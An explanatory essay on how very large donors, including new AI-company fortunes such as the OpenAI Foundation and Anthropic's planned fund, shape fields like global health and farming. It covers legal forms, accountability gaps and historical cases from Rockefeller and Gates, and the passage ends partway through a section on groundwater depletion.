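# Concentrated philanthropic power when AI systems decide where private fortunes go

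## How does a private fortune become public influence?

Concentrated philanthropic power is the ability of a few very large donors to set the priorities of a whole field, such as global health, agriculture or medical research, by choosing what to fund. Americans have argued about it since Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller turned steel and oil fortunes into libraries, universities and public health campaigns more than a century ago. The argument has returned because shares in AI companies are creating charitable fortunes that rival the largest existing ones, and because grantmakers have started using AI systems to help choose which applicants or projects receive money. For now, those systems mostly screen applications and offer advice. AI-driven allocation, in which a system's output largely determines which applicants are considered, how they rank or who gets paid, exists only in tiny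 experiments.

### Foundations, companies and accounts

A rich American who wants to give on a large scale usually picks among three legal forms, or combines them.

A private foundation is a charity usually funded by one donor, family or company. It has its own board and mainly makes grants to other organisations. In the US, most private foundations must distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, a requirement called the payout rule, and they file public tax returns that list their grants. The donor cannot take the money back, but may chair the board and fill it with relatives. After the donor's death, the trustees are supposed to follow donor intent, the purposes the donor set for the money. Carnegie put what remained of his fortune into a trust that still makes grants.

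A philanthropic LLC is an ordinary limited liability company that its owner uses for giving. It can make grants, invest in businesses or pay people directly, and it doesn't have to give away a minimum amount or publicly disclose its recipients. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organisations should get grants. The charity legally owns the money and could refuse a recommendation, though it seldom does. No federal rule sets a minimum payout for an account, and outsiders usually cannot trace a grant back to the donor.

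A foundation's grant-making normally begins with a strategy, in which the board picks a few fields and sets a budget for each. Programme officers, the employees who find, assess and oversee grants, then look for organisations that fit, sometimes by publishing a call for applications and very often by approaching people they already know. A candidate sends a short outline and, if the officer likes it, a full proposal with a budget. The officer checks the accounts, talks to references and perhaps to outside reviewers, and writes a memo recommending a yes or a no. Senior staff approve the smaller grants and the board approves the larger ones. The foundation pays in instalments as the recipient submits progress reports, and the officer's opinion of those reports strongly influences whether the grant is renewed. Unsuccessful applicants rarely learn much about why they were turned down. The holder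 of a donor-advised fund can choose a recipient and make a grant alone in an afternoon, without going through this process.

All this would be a more private matter if donors spent only their own money, but taxpayers carry part of the cost. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, put the public share at up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy American gives. They belong to the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for stricter rules on charity, and their figure is a ceiling. Still, the top federal tax rates do reproduce it. Take a founder who gives away $100 of shares that cost almost nothing to acquire:

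- The deduction cuts the founder's income tax by up to $35.
- The founder escapes the $20 of capital gains tax that a sale would have triggered.
- The gift has now really cost $45. Had the founder kept that sum until death, estate tax at 40% would have taken $18 of it.

Those savings add up to $73. Few donors collect the full amount, because annual limits cap the deduction and many rich families avoid much of the estate tax anyway. But even a donor who collects half chooses the purpose of a good deal of money that legislators would otherwise have had to spend.

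### From money to power

A grant can simply buy a service, such as a round of vaccinations. It becomes a source of power when it changes what other people do with their own time and money.

The most obvious way donors gain public influence is by directing attention. When a donor funds work on one problem, people build careers around it and hold conferences on it, and fewer people work on other problems. Rockefeller's $1 million campaign against hookworm, begun in 1909, drew public attention to a disease that many doctors in the American South had barely recognised.

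Funders also gain influence, less visibly, when organisations depend on their money. An organisation that gets half its income from one funder will hesitate to criticise that funder and will drift toward the work the funder likes to support. Dependence also leaves the organisation vulnerable if the money stops. Many international development groups learned this in 2025 when USAID, the US government's aid agency, suddenly collapsed, according to *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), an essay from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global. A private donor can withdraw just as abruptly, without having to explain the decision to a legislature.

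Private gifts can also direct public spending. Carnegie paid for a library building only if the town supplied the site and promised yearly upkeep from taxes, usually a tenth of the building's cost, so each gift committed local councils to spending for decades. Advisers to the new donors hope for something similar on a far larger scale. Stevens (2026) tells newly rich AI workers that their giving could "guide trillions in annual government funding" (*In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute*). All charitable giving in the United States totals roughly $600 billion a year, so the hope is to steer sums several times larger than the gifts.

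A donor can come to employ or fund most of the people who understand a subject. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has for years been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Many of the people best able to judge its grants have therefore received one or hope to receive one.

A donor needs no formal authority to influence public policy. For example, a health minister asks experts for advice, and those experts know most about the subjects that have received funding.

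### Who can call a donor to account?

Elected officials with comparable influence face voters, auditors and courts. Comparing donors with them requires a definition of accountability. Most scholars use the one Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens describes a relation with three parts: an actor who must explain and justify their conduct, a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences that the actor may face. If any part is missing for a decision that affects people, there is an accountability gap. A foundation can publish a long and candid annual report and still leave such a gap, because its readers cannot impose consequences.

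*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, lists seven mechanisms for holding the powerful accountable when they don't answer to voters. Grant and Keohane mainly had in mind bodies such as the World Bank and multinational firms, but the list fits foundations well.

| Mechanism | How it works | Reach over a private foundation |
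|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A superior can dismiss a subordinate, change the job or cut the pay. | Strong over staff. Nobody stands above the board. |
| Supervisory | One organisation oversees another, as member states oversee the World Bank. | Weak. Tax officials and state attorneys general watch for misuse of charitable money, with small staffs. |
| Fiscal | A funder demands reports and can stop paying. | Almost none once the endowment is in place. A living donor who still adds money keeps this lever. |
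| Legal | Courts and regulators enforce formal rules. | Real but narrow. Trustees may not enrich themselves, but a poor choice of cause breaks no rule. |
| Market | Investors and customers take their money elsewhere. | None. Recipients are not paying customers. |
| Peer | Similar organisations judge one another's work. | Some, through joint funding and shared evaluations. |
| Public reputational | Bad publicity costs an organisation its standing. | Some, where critics can afford to speak. |

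Fiscal and market mechanisms discipline most other organisations. A charity that wastes money loses donors and a bad restaurant loses customers, but an endowed foundation can back a failing idea for decades and still pay its staff. The mechanisms that constrain a foundation mostly protect the donor's wishes and the tax authorities' interests. A board can fire a programme officer who ignores the strategy, and an attorney general can sue a trustee who steals, but neither has to ask whether the strategy helped patients or farmers.

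Grant and Keohane also distinguish two views of who is entitled to judge how power is used: the people who entrusted it, or the people it affects. A foundation's power came from its donor, so on the first view the donor's trustees are the right judges and there is little to object to. On the second view, nearly everyone entitled to judge is outside the foundation and can hold it to account only through publicity.

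Publicity is an unreliable check on donors, because applicants hesitate to criticise a possible funder and critics with a large audience may focus on whatever embarrasses the donor. When the AI company Anthropic announced a large charitable fund in October 2026, a former White House official responded by circulating a 2010 blog post in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The fund had not yet named any recipients, so there were no grants to criticise.

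### The new AI fortunes

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The Gates Foundation, long the largest private foundation in the United States, had an endowment of about $77 billion at the end of 2024. The gap has probably widened since. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, about four times the Gates endowment, though investors may not agree to pay that much.

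Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no nonprofit parent, and its charitable money comes from several sources, the newest of which is a company fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund would be a philanthropic LLC wholly owned by Anthropic. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. In an AFP report republished by The New Indian Express, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, describes the trade-off of not using a foundation: "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has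 promised to report on the fund's activities.

The plan needs stockholders' approval. As of October 21, they had not yet given it, and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A month later, after the company had gone public, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* still described the 5% as a pledge. The vote may not be much of an outside check, because the seven co-founders could carry an ordinary majority vote by themselves. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally once the company is listed. However, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company has the authority to elect most of the directors,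 and the board would decide on any later additions to the fund.

The co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic also matched employees' share donations, at three to one for early hires, and Olson reports that about half the staff take part in donation matching. By the company's count, the fund, pledges and staff donations total roughly a fifth of its shares.

In November 2026, Anthropic sold stock at $83 a share and raised about $119.5 billion, including a private placement with seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which makes the planned 5% worth about $75 billion and the full fifth about $300 billion. In early December the shares closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), at which the same holdings would be worth around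 $108 billion and $430 billion. These are values on paper, and existing holders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the public offering. Nearly all the rest of the proceeds went to the company to run its business.

How much of the wealth will reach recipients in a given year is much less certain. The most quoted estimate comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), a May essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments firm Stripe, who calls her sums napkin maths. She valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $220 billion, the co-founders' pledges at $90 billion and the Anthropic employees' donor-advised funds at $60 billion, a total of $370 billion. If the holders spent 10% a year, they would add $37 billion to annual giving. If both companies doubled in value and the holders spent 15%, the figure would approach $100 billion. Americans gave $617 billion in 2025, according to Bloomerang's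 *There's No Generosity Crisis* (2026), so the added giving would equal about 6% to 16% of the present total. Ransohoff wrote before Anthropic announced its fund and before the share sale, and higher share prices raise the total she calculated.

Her critics mostly dispute the 10% figure. Nick Allardice, who heads the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, puts the usual rate of giving by the ultra-wealthy at about 1.2% of assets a year, according to Geneva Global. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4.4 billion a year. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, is also wary of the numbers, given the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

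But Allardice's rate measures giving from personal fortunes, and most of Ransohoff's $370 billion has already left private hands. The largest part belongs to a nonprofit, and the employees' part is in donor-advised funds. She cites average payouts of 5 to 9% a year for foundations and 20 to 25% for donor-advised funds. The Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year, close to 12% of its endowment, though new gifts have helped to refill it. Allardice's low rate fits the co-founders' pledges best, since nobody yet knows how fast they will give. But EconoTimes reported that the OpenAI Foundation expected in March to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That $1 billion is less than 0.5% of the value Ransohoff put on its stake. So the sceptics look right about the pace of giving so far, though few dispute the size of the holdings.

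Even the sceptics' $4.4 billion would be about half of what the Gates Foundation spends, and it would come from a small group of people. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where evidence suggests they do the most good, and which favours causes with measurable results, such as global health and AI safety. At the upper end, the difficulty is staffing. Ransohoff estimates that $50 billion a year would pay for about six Gates Foundations, and thinks the people and organisations needed to spend it well mostly do not exist yet. A donor giving that much could hire thousands of programme officers or use software to do much of the reading they would otherwise do.

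## What happened when foundations set priorities in global health?

The Rockefeller campaign against hookworm was an early test of whether a private donor could push governments to look after public health. Hookworm larvae live in soil contaminated with human waste, enter the body through bare feet and settle in the gut, where they cause anaemia and exhaustion. The zoologist Charles Stiles found the parasite across the coastal plain of the American South in 1902. Many families there had no sanitation, and the states' health services were "weak to nonexistent", according to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*.

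John D. Rockefeller chose the twelve commissioners himself. Most were scientists and educators, but the list printed at the time in *Second International Conference on Leprosy* also includes his son, his lawyer and one of his business managers. Other diseases killed more people in the region than hookworm did. *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* explains the choice of hookworm partly by publicity: a campaign against a notorious worm could quickly win national sympathy and expose the filthy conditions in which deadlier diseases also spread. Travelling dispensaries checked stool samples for eggs, handed out the drug thymol and taught families to build privies.

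The commission treated several hundred thousand people in about five years. The economist Hoyt Bleakley found in 2007 that school attendance afterwards rose fastest where hookworm had been most common. David Roodman later re-ran the analysis with more census data and concluded that those places had been catching up before the campaign began, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Many patients also caught hookworm again, because treatment reached communities faster than privies did.

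The Rockefeller Foundation, created in 1913, took the method abroad. *The Outlawry of Disease* (1923) reprints its health board's view that public health was "essentially a function of government" and that private money should rouse public opinion until officials set up permanent services. *Evidence and strategies for malaria prevention and control* describes how the foundation offered short-term help, renewable once, and designed the field strategy that local staff followed. The foundation expected the state to pay after it left. Governments could therefore refuse a campaign, a stronger veto than many later recipients had, but they had much less say over which disease came first.

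Short contracts suited campaigns against single diseases, because a team can count cured patients or dead mosquitoes within a couple of years, while a network of ordinary clinics takes much longer to show results. The approach had successes, but the foundation made one large miscalculation, about yellow fever. In 1916 it set out to eradicate the disease worldwide, according to *Exploiting the Legacy of the Arbovirus Hunters*. By 1922 its president could report that the few known cases on land were in Mexico, northern Brazil and parts of the West African coast (*Internationalising Health*, 1923). Researchers then found the virus circulating among forest monkeys, where no campaign could reach it, which made eradication impossible. The foundation's laboratories had meanwhile worked out how to study the virus in mice, and in 1937 they produced the vaccine that doctors still use.

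The foundation also fought malaria, in Mississippi and Arkansas from 1915 and later in Italy, where teams poisoned mosquito larvae with the insecticide Paris green (*Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*). The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency founded in 1948, adopted this belief in campaigns. It launched a global malaria eradication programme in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969.

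### Gates builds new institutions

The Gates Foundation began work in 2000, when Bill and Melinda Gates merged their earlier charities. In 2007 it spent $1.22 billion on global health, according to McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*. By then it had outgrown the Rockefeller Foundation, which spent $170 million that year on all its causes. WHO's annual budget was about $1.65 billion.

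Some of the largest early grants created new organisations. In 1999 the Gates Foundation committed $750 million over five years to what became Gavi, a partnership with WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank. Gavi pools donations, buys vaccines in bulk and supplies them to poor countries, which pay a growing share of the cost as their incomes rise. The foundation had given Gavi $4 billion by 2020, according to Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020). Governments have given more. Their pledges were decisive in raising $4.3 billion at a London donor meeting in 2011, as the news round-up *Agencies* reported.

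Those governments sit on Gavi's board, where the foundation holds one of 28 seats, and they have sometimes prevailed. In 2005 Gavi opened a separate funding stream for health systems, meaning clinics, staff and supply chains, although people inside Gavi told the researcher Katerini Storeng that Bill Gates strongly opposed such spending. According to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, foundation employees who sit on the boards of organisations it funds should disclose the position and stay out of decisions on the grant. If that is impossible, they need only documented approval from a manager, who also works for the foundation.

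In 2007 the foundation gave the University of Washington $105 million to create what is now the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The institute estimates how many people die of each disease in each country, and health ministries and donors use the results to decide what to fund. This gave a private donor's grantee a large role in work that had belonged to WHO, an intergovernmental body that publishes its own estimates. The institute and WHO signed an agreement in 2018 to work together. The institute's figures attribute most deaths to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which the foundation has largely left to others. Critics of the foundation cite such figures against it, and the figures are some evidence against the worry that a funder with strong views about diseases will get numbers that suit it.

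### The malaria memo

In the late 1990s, before the Gates Foundation entered the field, malaria research received about $84 million a year from all sources. The foundation alone spent roughly $1.2 billion on it between 2000 and early 2008, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008).

Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, thought the Gates Foundation's money was damaging the science. He said so in a memorandum to WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, which the New York Times obtained in February 2008. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding tied to that of others in the group (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). Each therefore had an interest in protecting the others' work, since a harsh review of a colleague's results may undermine a programme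 that pays for both scientists. Kochi also feared that the foundation would take over WHO's role in deciding which treatments countries should adopt.

Kochi's main example was a treatment called IPTi, in which nurses give infants a malaria drug during routine vaccination visits, whether or not the infants are ill. He considered the evidence weak and complained of aggressive pressure on WHO to recommend the treatment.

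Tadataka Yamada, the foundation's head of global health, rejected the charge, saying that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review. WHO said the memo did not represent its views, a statement that *Science: money = influence* (2008), a post on a bioethics blog, noted with approval. Kochi had asked the heads of other health agencies whether they had similar trouble with the foundation (Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*), but no public revolt followed.

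In March Kochi objected again, this time to the foundation's goal of eradicating malaria. Melinda Gates had said the previous autumn that "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria", and Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* credits that statement with helping to shift the whole field. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*, researchers moved towards tools that only an eradication campaign would need, including a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from passing on the parasite but would not protect the person vaccinated. Kochi wanted the money spent on measures such as mosquito nets, and hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within decades (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008)).

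By May 2009 Kochi was the programme's "former head", in the words of McCoy and colleagues. It is unclear whether he lost the job because of the memo. He had many other enemies, having started his tenure by attacking drug companies, as Sarah Boseley describes in *Arata Kochi*. The foundation kept funding WHO, giving it about $3.5 million in October 2008 to train managers of malaria drug and vaccine trials (Gates Foundation's *World Health Organization* (2008)).

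Kochi lost the argument over IPTi itself. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the evidence in 2008 and judged the treatment worth pursuing. Pooled trials suggested that it prevented about 30% of malaria episodes in the first year of life, and WHO recommended it in 2010, though very few countries adopted it. Kochi may well have been too harsh about the treatment. But the foundation had paid for the trials, and the National Academy of Sciences, the institute's parent body, was also a grantee, so even the review that answered Kochi came from within the group of organisations he was worried about.

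### Counting the grants

In 2009, McCoy and colleagues published the first systematic outside review of the Gates Foundation's global health grants. They collected all the grants from January 1998 to December 2007 that they could find on the foundation's websites, and sorted them by recipient, place, activity and disease. The 1,094 grants were worth $8.95 billion, and 20 organisations received 65% of the money.

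About 40% of the foundation's grant money went to international bodies such as Gavi and WHO. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients based in the United States, 13% to Europe and other rich countries, and 5% to low-income and middle-income countries. Of the foundation's 659 grants to non-profit organisations, 37 went to groups based in poorer countries. PATH, a health charity in the foundation's home city of Seattle, received $949 million. McCoy and colleagues wondered whether such a recipient was independent or was in effect the foundation's agent.

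They also thought the foundation chose recipients largely through personal networks, with no clear process of independent review. This fits an earlier report, *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health*, in which Walgate found that just three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year. One recommendation was a $40 million malaria grant to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, about twenty times what the school would normally have considered large.

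In a letter, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, several malaria grantees called the study's treatment of recipients in poorer countries "a serious flaw", because an American university often passes much of its grant to partners in Africa or Asia. McCoy and colleagues had already admitted this. The objection weakens any claim about where the money was finally spent more than it weakens the finding about control, since the organisation that signs the contract usually picks the partners and writes the budget.

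The medical journal The Lancet published the study alongside an editorial, *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009), which answered its own question with "a great deal, but...". It called for the foundation to be more open and to match its grants more closely to the burden of disease. Some things have since changed. The foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet* now lists offices in five African cities, and its *Annual Report 2025* promises more money and decision-making power for local leaders. But institutions in rich countries still receive large sums. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* reports that British organisations received over $3.5 billion between 1997 and 2024, including $338 million for Imperial College London.

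### Paying for the World Health Organization

WHO's member states pay compulsory dues, which the organisation can spend on whatever its governing assembly approves. Governments, foundations and companies also make voluntary contributions, which they can earmark for specific projects. Dues covered 75% of WHO's revenue in the early 1970s. Voluntary contributions now supply about 90%, and roughly nine-tenths of that money is earmarked, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, complained in 2014 that her budget was "driven by what I call donor interests".

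The Gates Foundation gave WHO $320.9 million in 2024, about 10% of the $3.172 billion in total revenue reported in WHO's *Audited financial statements 2024 (A78/18)* (2025). WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) shows that none of the foundation's money went into the accounts for flexible funds. About $202 million went into a category that mainly covers polio. The US government also put none of its $447 million in voluntary money into the flexible accounts, but Britain put about four-fifths of its contribution there, which shows that a large donor can give without choosing the projects.

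*Who's leading WHO?* (2025), by Jonathan Kennedy and Riddhi Thakrar, is the newest long-run count of the foundation's grants to WHO. It found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, according to BMJ Group, which published the study. Their earlier count, covering 1998 to 2022, found that every grant was earmarked. The main purposes are below, and the first three overlap because a grant for polio vaccination counts under each.

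| Purpose of the grants to WHO, 2000–2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | over half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

These numbers cover only grants to WHO, and the foundation may pay for health systems through other organisations. Still, they look a lot like the pattern McCoy and colleagues criticised sixteen years earlier. Kennedy and Thakrar mostly blame governments, which refused for four decades to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs. The foundation largely agrees. Its spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments should fund and lead WHO, and that the foundation hoped its own share would shrink.

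The Gates Foundation became WHO's largest single funder when the United States, which had supplied nearly a fifth of the budget, left in January 2026, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth and expected to shrink from 9,401 staff to 7,360 by June 2026. Both the foundation's own staff and outside experts told Undark (2025) that it cannot fill a gap that large. Member states approved a 20% rise in dues in 2025 (WHO) and plan for dues to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, up from 16% in 2020–21.

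The foundation has its greatest influence in WHO on polio, where it supplied 56.5% of the agency's funding in 2022 and 2023. Governments voted for eradication at WHO's assembly in 1988, long before the foundation existed. But as other donors become less willing to give, the foundation has increasing influence over whether the effort continues. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, donors pledged $1.9 billion, of which $1.2 billion came from the foundation, according to Health Policy Watch. The pledges cut the programme's shortfall up to 2029 from $2.3 billion to $440 million.

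Critics point out that malaria and HIV kill far more people than polio, yet the foundation's grants to WHO for mosquito-borne diseases totalled only $296.9 million over 25 years. Defenders usually reply that polio would return if vaccination campaigns stopped early, while eradication would permanently protect children and save money, as it did with smallpox. That argument depends on achieving eradication. Reported wild polio cases fell by 56% in 2025, but WHO's *Executive Overview* still lists eradication among the areas where the agency fell short. A government that thought the money would do more good elsewhere could say so in the assembly, but the foundation could still fund polio.

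### How much credit the foundation can take

Around 10 million children under five died in 2000, but by the early 2020s just under 5 million died each year. Vaccines account for a large part of this decline. Using modelling, WHO estimates that immunisation averted 154 million deaths over 50 years and accounted for 40% of the fall in infant mortality.

Most of the credit for the lives saved over those 50 years should go to others. The period began in 1974, so the foundation was absent for half of it, and the largest share of the lives saved comes from measles vaccine, which dates from the 1960s. Polio cases also fell from an estimated 350,000 in 1988 to fewer than 3,000 in 2000, before the foundation was a major funder. Its money has helped to keep cases low and to fund work on preventing the last ones, which are the most expensive to prevent.

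Gavi is a better case. By 2025, about 86 million girls in Gavi-supported countries had received the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Rich countries had taken up new vaccines years before poor ones, and the foundation's first $750 million did much to start closing that gap. But governments paid for most of the doses, and national health workers gave the injections. No one can say how many of the children would have gone unvaccinated without the foundation, because governments might have built something similar later or on a smaller scale.

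The malaria vaccine RTS,S is the clearest link between a foundation's priorities and better health. The drug company GSK had worked on it since the 1980s, with little prospect of profit because the children who needed it lived in poor countries. In 2005, the Gates Foundation gave PATH $107.6 million to take it through clinical development. WHO then coordinated pilots in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, in which some districts got the vaccine early and others later. Child mortality fell by 13% where children got the vaccine, and hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 22%. By early 2026, 25 countries were using malaria vaccines, which reached more than 10 million children a year. The comparison between districts provides unusually strong evidence that the vaccine reduced deaths, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for the trials at that time. Even in this case, Gavi and other international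 funders paid for the pilots, and a second vaccine, from Oxford University, is now also in use.

This evidence also bears on Kochi's complaint about priorities. In 2008 many experts considered a malaria vaccine a distant hope, and a funder that followed their view would have bought more nets and skipped the trials. Nets also save many lives, and the 13% figure doesn't measure what the same money would have achieved if spent on them. It does suggest that a donor who can ignore prevailing opinion will sometimes be right. The Gates Foundation describes this as its purpose, writing in its *Strategy Overview* (2011) that it concentrates on problems that get "too little attention and funding".

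Some of the progress has proved fragile. The Gates Foundation expected 2025 to be the first year this century in which child deaths rose.

### A closing date

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation, which had spent $100 billion in its first 25 years, would spend another $200 billion over the next 20 and then close (Fortune (2025)). It had planned to continue until 20 years after its founders' deaths. The new plan averages about $10 billion a year. In 2025 the foundation spent $8.47 billion, including $749 million on polio and $474 million on immunisation.

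A very small group made the decision. For fifteen years the foundation's only three trustees were the Gateses and the investor Warren Buffett. It added outside board members in 2022, after the Gateses divorced and Buffett resigned, which is probably the most important change in its governance so far. Its chief executive now works "under the direction of Bill Gates and our governing board". Neither WHO nor the countries that receive the foundation's vaccines had a vote on the closing date, though they got 20 years' notice, far more than USAID gave. By 2045 member states will need to replace about a tenth of WHO's income, in addition to the American money they are already struggling to replace.

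## What happened when foundations set out to change farming?

The Rockefeller Foundation began to work on hunger while its health teams were still fighting malaria and yellow fever. In 1943 it opened a research programme with Mexico's agriculture ministry to breed better wheat, maize and beans. Seeds from this programme and its successors, grown with fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests across much of Asia and Latin America. An American aid official named the change the Green Revolution in 1968.

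The wheat breeders in Mexico, led by Norman Borlaug, first tackled rust, a fungal disease. They released a resistant variety in 1948 and began breeding plants with shorter stems in the mid-1950s. Borlaug took seeds of the short wheat to India in 1963. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that farmers in South Asia had sown the new wheats on nearly 10 million hectares by 1970 and on about two-thirds of the region's wheat land by 1978.

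The Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960. Breeders cross two existing varieties and select the best descendants over several generations, so it helps to make many crosses. India's national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the new institute averaged more than 2,500. One cross from 1962 became IR8, the first of the new rices to spread across Asia.

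American officials supported the research alongside the foundations, partly because they worried that hungry peasants would join communist revolutions. As more centres opened, the cost became more than two foundations could afford. In 1971 the World Bank, United Nations agencies, governments and foundations agreed to share it through a network called CGIAR, which by 2021 had fifteen centres and spent nearly $1 billion a year.

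### Seed, fertiliser and water

A traditional wheat plant is tall and puts much of its energy into straw. If a farmer gives it a lot of fertiliser, the head of grain grows too heavy and the plant falls over. The new varieties had short, stiff stems and put more of their energy into grain, so they could use heavy doses of fertiliser. On poor soil without fertiliser, they lost much of their advantage.

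Fertiliser in turn does little in dry ground, because roots take up nutrients dissolved in water. One failed rainy season could also ruin a farmer who had borrowed to buy fertiliser. Irrigation reduced that risk and in many places allowed a second crop each year.

Foundations could pay for crop breeding, but governments had to build the canals and guarantee grain prices. McArthur (2013) reviewed the history in *Good Things Grow in Scaled Packages* and found that each country's green revolution was typically a distinct policy event backed by an active public sector. India's government imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, subsidised fertiliser and promised to buy the harvest. Foreign donors had shaped that choice, but Indian voters could at least vote out the ministers who made it.

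### The gains

Countries that adopted the new seeds were changing in many other ways, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the seeds' effect. Gollin and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in when improved seed for each crop arrived. Improved rice and wheat arrived in 1965 and maize soon afterwards, but barley, sorghum and millet did not arrive until the 1980s. The international centres' research determined those dates, so they did not depend on how well any particular country was doing.

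Researchers compared crops that had new varieties with crops in the same country and year that did not, across 90 developing countries. A drought or road-building programme that affected all crops equally would not distort this comparison. They then estimated each country's expected boost by weighting each crop's gain by its share of the country's farming before the Green Revolution. If rice made up 60% of a country's output and gained 50%, while cassava made up the rest and gained nothing, the expected boost would be 30%. They then tested whether countries with a larger expected boost grew richer.

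"Two Blades of Grass," a 2021 paper by Douglas Gollin and two colleagues, estimates that the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution raised food crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. The population would have been 223 million larger, because the new varieties lowered birth rates. They also tended to reduce the amount of land farmed. The yield estimate is more secure than the income estimate, since many of the countries that relied on rice and wheat were in Asia, where incomes also rose for other reasons. The paper discloses that Gollin had served on a panel that assesses the impact of CGIAR, the research network that developed many of the varieties.

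Health research points the same way. In *The Green revolution and infant mortality in India*, Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues (2020) compared changes in infant deaths across places that adopted the new seed to different degrees. Infant mortality fell with adoption, and rural children, boys and low-caste children gained most. In an earlier version of the paper, they also compared children of the same mother, so that lasting differences between families could not explain this result. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (2020), which covers more than 600,000 children in 37 countries, estimates that infant mortality fell by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points from a starting level of 18%. Few projects that foundations helped to start have a documented benefit of that size.

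### Water, inequality and lost crops

Some of the fertiliser ended up in drinking water. To study its effects, Brainerd and Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, used differences in when Indian states plant, and therefore fertilise. Menon's (2013) summary of the research, *The unintended child health consequences of the green revolution in India*, reports that babies were more likely to die within a month of birth if their mothers had been exposed to the chemicals in the month after conception. This is consistent with the finding that infant deaths fell overall, because Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the net effect of the seeds, including harm from the fertiliser used with them. However, a local comparison may miss pollution that flows downstream.

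Irrigation has also drained aquifers. In 2009 the hydrologist Matthew Rodell and colleagues used satellite measurements of gravity to estimate that three states in north-west India had lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater in six years. Government policy made the problem worse by keeping electricity for pumps cheap.

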